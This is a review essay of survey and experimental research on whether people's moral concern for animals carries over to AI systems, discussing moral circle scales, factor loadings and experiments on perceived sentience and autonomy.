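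In *On AI Personhood Without Sentience*, Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, argues that AI agents without any feelings could soon satisfy John Rawls's political conception of the person. Roughly, Rawls's persons have a sense of justice and their own idea of what makes a life good. Lazar allows that this may be a reason to revise or reject Rawls's conception. Accepting such agents as persons instead would, he thinks, require "a new moral Venn diagram" more than a larger moral circle. The agents might be able to take part in politics as citizens without being able to suffer, so it would make little sense to ask whether they are closer to the center of a circle than a cow, which can suffer but can't act as a citizen.

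The best reply is that these problems affect single scores much more than the research as a whole. A survey can ask separately, as AIMS does, whether an AI has feelings, whether it deserves respect and whether it should have legal rights. The essay also gives advocates a reason to concentrate on attitudes. It argues, very tentatively, that decision-makers in the far future will know more and have more control over their surroundings than people do today, so their behavior will depend mostly on their attitudes. Present attitudes are also more likely than present behavior to influence those future attitudes. That may be right about the far future, but factory farming shows how weakly people's beliefs about animals can affect their behavior today.

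## What studies of AI show about the transfer

Several of these objections depend on what people think, so researchers can test them by asking about AI directly. Most of the studies come from Sentience Institute, but Rottman's group seems to have asked about AI too. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, report that Rottman and colleagues had people place a supercomputer, an intelligent robot and a self-driving car in their moral circles, and that people put all three at the fringes. If so, Rottman's work bears on AI more directly than the abstract of the 2021 article suggests. It still doesn't quite support the Institute's claim that most people leave AI outside the moral circle, because on the MES the fringes are just inside the boundary.

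Researchers can't tell from a low ranking whether concern transfers. They need to know how concern for AI varies from person to person and what raises it.

### Does a wide moral circle predict concern for AI?

The most direct evidence comes from *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences*, a survey Pauketat and Anthis ran in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. They analyzed answers from 283 Americans on Prolific, after excluding 17 who failed an attention check. On average, participants used AI or saw media about it only a few times a year. Their answers are out of date as a measure of public opinion, but the relationships between the answers may have held up better.

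The survey included an MES shortened from 30 entities to 12, two of which were "robot" and "AI". Totals could run from 0 to 36 and averaged 17.29. They correlated at .30 with support for policies that protect AI, at .24 with willingness to campaign for AI rights, and at .08 with the amount of mind that participants saw in current AI. The .08 correlation could easily be due to chance, and even the strongest of these, .30, means that the totals accounted for only 9% of the variation in policy support. By comparison, policy support and willingness to campaign correlated at .77.

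Since two of the twelve entities are themselves AI, the totals partly measure the very thing they are supposed to predict. The distortion could be large. Let A be the points for the two AI items, R the points for the other ten, and P policy support. The total is A + R, and its correlation with P is:

r(A + R, P) = r(A, P) × SD(A)/SD(A + R) + r(R, P) × SD(R)/SD(A + R)

The totals had a standard deviation of 4.78. Suppose, using three made-up numbers, that the score on the AI items (A) has a standard deviation of 1.5 and correlates at .5 with policy support and at .3 with concern for the ten other entities (R). The AI items then contribute .5 × 1.5/4.78, or about .16, which is roughly half of the .30 correlation between the totals and policy support. R would have a standard deviation of about 4.1 and correlate with policy support at only about .17.

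Measurement error in these two short questionnaires has the opposite effect. Correcting for their reliability (.80 and .89) would raise the correlation from .30 to about .36. The relation is modest whichever adjustment matters more.

The survey also shows that a wide circle and concern for AI have different predictors. Pauketat and Anthis used 30 demographic facts, traits and attitudes to predict each outcome. Together these explained 17% of the variation in MES totals but 70% of the variation in moral exclusion of AI, which is the belief that fairness doesn't apply to artificial beings. Participants who were one standard deviation higher in techno-animism scored 0.38 standard deviations lower on moral exclusion, but their MES totals were practically the same as everyone else's. Science fiction fans also excluded AI less, but their circles weren't significantly wider. Global citizenship,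 a feeling of belonging to the world and sharing responsibility for it, was the trait that best predicted a wide circle, but it was only weakly related to moral exclusion of AI.

Another result fits poorly with the gateway idea. If prejudice against machines (substratism) had the same root as prejudice against other species and races, it should also correlate with social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy, but the correlation was only .16. However, few participants liked hierarchy (the average was 2.26 on a scale from 1 to 7), and a trait that varies little in a sample tends to correlate weakly with other traits.

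That is one reason to be careful with Prolific, which supplied the participants for Pauketat and Anthis's study and for most of the later experiments. In the Institute's 2024 comparison, the Prolific and Ipsos samples gave significantly different answers to 82% of the AIMS questions. If the 2021 participants were as unconcerned about AI as the 2024 Prolific sample, their averages are too low for the public as a whole. It is harder to guess whether the correlations are too low or too high, and finding out would require a representative sample that answered both sets of questions.

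### Does AI group with animals, nature or people?

Factor analysis finds questions whose answers rise and fall together. If people who rate chickens highly also tend to rate chimpanzees highly, those two questions will tend to share a factor. A question's "loading" shows how strongly it is associated with a factor. Pauketat and Anthis used factor analysis on 38 questions, 12 from the MES and 26 about the minds, treatment and rights of AI. They settled on six factors and counted only loadings of .35 or more. The table gives the three factors relevant to the MES entities, using the researchers' names for them.

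| Entity | Comfortable Expansion | Novel Expansion | Practical Consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person of a different religion | **.78** | −.05 | −.04 |
| Neighbor | **.70** | −.09 | −.06 |
| Charity worker | **.70** | −.03 | .01 |
| Refugee | **.68** | .00 | .02 |
| Chimpanzee | **.57** | .26 | .09 |
| Chicken | **.49** | .28 | .02 |
| Murderer | **.43** | −.03 | .01 |
| Apple tree | .28 | **.46** | −.06 |
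| Coral reef | .27 | .29 | .04 |
| Family member | .13 | −.11 | .00 |
| Robot | .13 | **.35** | **.37** |
| AI | .16 | **.37** | **.39** |

Chimpanzees and chickens loaded on the same factor as people, including refugees and murderers. Robots and AI shared a weaker factor with apple trees, and they loaded about equally on Practical Consideration, whose other items are questions about fairness, rights and policies for AI. Concern for AI was mostly associated with other opinions about AI. The link with apple trees is weak evidence that participants treated AI as part of nature, since coral reefs didn't load on that factor strongly enough to count.

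The design may have encouraged this result. The analysis included 26 other questions about AI, so the robot and AI items had many similar items to group with. An analysis of the 12 MES entities alone might have placed them nearer to the animals. Items with similarly low scores can also end up on the same factor for statistical reasons unrelated to their meaning. That may help to explain the odd pairing of AI with apple trees, but it can't fully explain it, because murderers also scored low and still grouped with people.

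The same data could show whether anyone values AI above marginalized people, a comparison AIMS doesn't allow, because each participant rated a refugee, a robot and an AI on the same scale. The article doesn't report the differences between these ratings, but the data are public.

Despite the factor analysis, Pauketat and Anthis suggest that concern may generalize from animals to AI, or from AI to animals. Their evidence comes from a $2 bonus that participants could keep or share with one of five organizations. Participants gave 29 cents on average, mostly to Mercy For Animals and the World Wildlife Fund. People who gave more also supported AI policies slightly more (a correlation of .13), excluded AI slightly less (−.15) and valued the feelings of future AI slightly more (.12). These correlations account for only 1% to 2% of the variation, and donations were not significantly related to willingness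 to campaign for AI rights. The correlations might also arise because generous people give more to any charity and are kinder about AI. The matching questions in AIMS are better evidence of a link between concern for animals and concern for AI.

More recently, Ladak and colleagues asked 975 Americans about 14 real AI systems and 12 other entities, including a rock, an ant, a chimpanzee and a corporation. Each participant saw a picture and a two-sentence description of 13 of the 26. All 14 systems ranked above the rock and below the ant on moral patiency, the capacity to be treated rightly or wrongly. Of the AI systems, the robot dog Jennie ranked highest and the Roomba vacuum cleaner lowest. Participants thought ChatGPT was about as capable of pleasure and pain as the rock.

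Participants held a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee, but gave it less protection from harm than an ant. No animal in the study had that combination. This suggests that people don't simply see AI as a very lowly animal, and that findings about which animals people protect can cover only part of their moral reaction to AI.

### Do the same things raise concern?

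Rottman found that tree-huggers tend to see more mind in animals than human-lovers do. In the 2021 survey, a general tendency to anthropomorphize predicted only how much mind participants saw in current AI and how much they valued its feelings, out of all the outcomes measured. Some of the questions used to measure this tendency were about animals, such as how far a cheetah experiences emotions.

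Substratism was a far stronger predictor. A difference of one standard deviation in substratism went with a difference of 0.48 standard deviations in moral exclusion of AI. Part of this relation is a matter of definition, because someone who agrees that artificial beings always count for less than humans has nearly answered the question of whether fairness applies to them. The substratism questions came from animal research, and this overlap makes the result weaker evidence that such research applies to AI than it first appears.

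Human-likeness plays a much larger role in experiments that compare AI systems than in surveys of this kind, which compare people. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) showed each of 1,163 Americans 13 pairs of imaginary artificial beings and asked which being in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. The beings varied at random on 11 features, and each participant saw seven of those features. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that participants would choose a being. Most of the comparisons are between beings that had the feature "to a great extent" and beings that had it "not at all".

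| Feature | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognizes emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Human-like body, compared with no body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | 10.6 |
| Companion, compared with working for a business | 9.9 |
| Complex program | 9.1 |
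| Great intelligence, compared with some | 8.4 |

The effect of emotional expression fits the research on animals, since people give more concern to creatures that seem to feel. The effects of moral judgment and cooperation fit it less well, because people don't expect animals to have moral principles before they deserve protection. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AI as a threat and grant it the most concern only if it shows good intentions. In *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, an earlier write-up of the same experiment, Ladak, Harris and Anthis concluded instead that people care more about artificial beings the more human they seem in mind, body and behavior. The data fit both explanations, because an AI with moral judgment is both more human-like and less frightening. Participants also had to choose between two beings even if they thought it fine to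 harm either, so the results show which AI people would rather spare, not how much they care about it.

The newest experiments test the effects of sentience and autonomy separately. For *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2026), Pauketat, Shank and colleagues told 2,702 Americans about Corion, a fictional office assistant. In the first experiment (254 people), Corion either acted on its own goals or could do nothing without being turned on. In the second (256 people), it either had sensations and moods or had none. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

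| Outcome | Autonomy | Sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Mind attributed to Corion | 1.47 | 2.14 |
| Belief that AI deserves good treatment | 0.44 | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Belief that fairness applies to AI | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Belief that AI may be harmful | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Support for bans on advanced AI | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.30 |

The third and fourth experiments (741 and 1,451 people) varied both sentience and autonomy. Sentience raised moral consideration in both experiments, though it explained only 2% to 4% of the variation. Autonomy usually raised it too, by about the same amount or less. Across all four experiments and every outcome, the average effect was 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. Those averages are high largely because they include the large changes in how much mind participants saw in Corion, and the effects on moral consideration were far smaller.

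Telling people that an AI can feel makes them care about it somewhat more, as it does with animals. Autonomy, however, raised both moral consideration for AI and fear of it, while sentience no longer raised fear in the two larger experiments. An AI that gains sympathy by acting on its own may lose some of it by seeming dangerous, a problem that rarely arises for animals such as chickens.

These participants were also surprisingly willing to believe that Corion had feelings. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its sentience at 69 when the description said it had feelings and at 6 when the description said it had none. Participants in Ladak and Caviola's 2025 experiments were much more skeptical. They attributed no more feeling to a digital copy of a brain than to an ant, perhaps because they had to decide for themselves whether the copy could feel anything. In real disputes about AI, no one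 can simply stipulate that an AI is sentient, so the Corion experiments probably overestimate how much concern a sentient AI would attract.

The results provide some evidence of spillover. A story about one fictional assistant slightly changed attitudes to robots and AI in general, as measured by questions about good treatment and fairness. But this is transfer from one AI to others, and the Institute's hopes for animal advocacy require transfer from animals to AI.

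*Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Intelligence*, by Ladak, Wilks and Anthis, describes two older experiments that offer the closest comparison of animals and AI. In one, 271 Americans read about the life of a farmed pig, from its crowded pen to its slaughter. In the other, 273 read about a digital copy of a human brain that worked in a factory until its owners shut it down as obsolete. Some readers were told to imagine how the pig or the copy felt, some were told to stay objective, and the rest got no instructions. The instructions made little difference to average concern, measured on a scale from 1 to 7.

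| Instructions | Concern for farmed pigs | Concern for brain copies |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine its feelings | 5.12 | 3.95 |
| Stay objective | 4.93 | 4.04 |
| None | 4.72 | 4.05 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. With about 90 people in each group, the experiments could have missed a small benefit for the pigs, but the results for the brain copies were not even in the hoped-for direction.

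In both experiments, readers who felt more compassion and similar emotions also expressed more moral concern, with a correlation of .54 for pigs and .61 for brain copies. Compared with staying objective, imagining the other's feelings increased compassion and a sense of closeness, both of which went with greater concern. Ladak and colleagues think that staying objective had its own benefits, perhaps because it helped people reason that species or material shouldn't matter, and that these benefits canceled out the gain. Since they measured compassion and closeness without manipulating them separately, they can't be sure that either one caused the concern.

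Neither experiment was designed to test spillover between animals and AI, but both included questions about other groups. Controlling for concern for those groups reduced the indirect effects of imagining the pig's feelings by about a third, which suggests that some of the extra concern was general. It made almost no difference for the brain copy. Imagining a pig's life may therefore have made people slightly more caring toward others, but the researchers asked those readers about dogs, rocks, trees, family and other people, not about AI.
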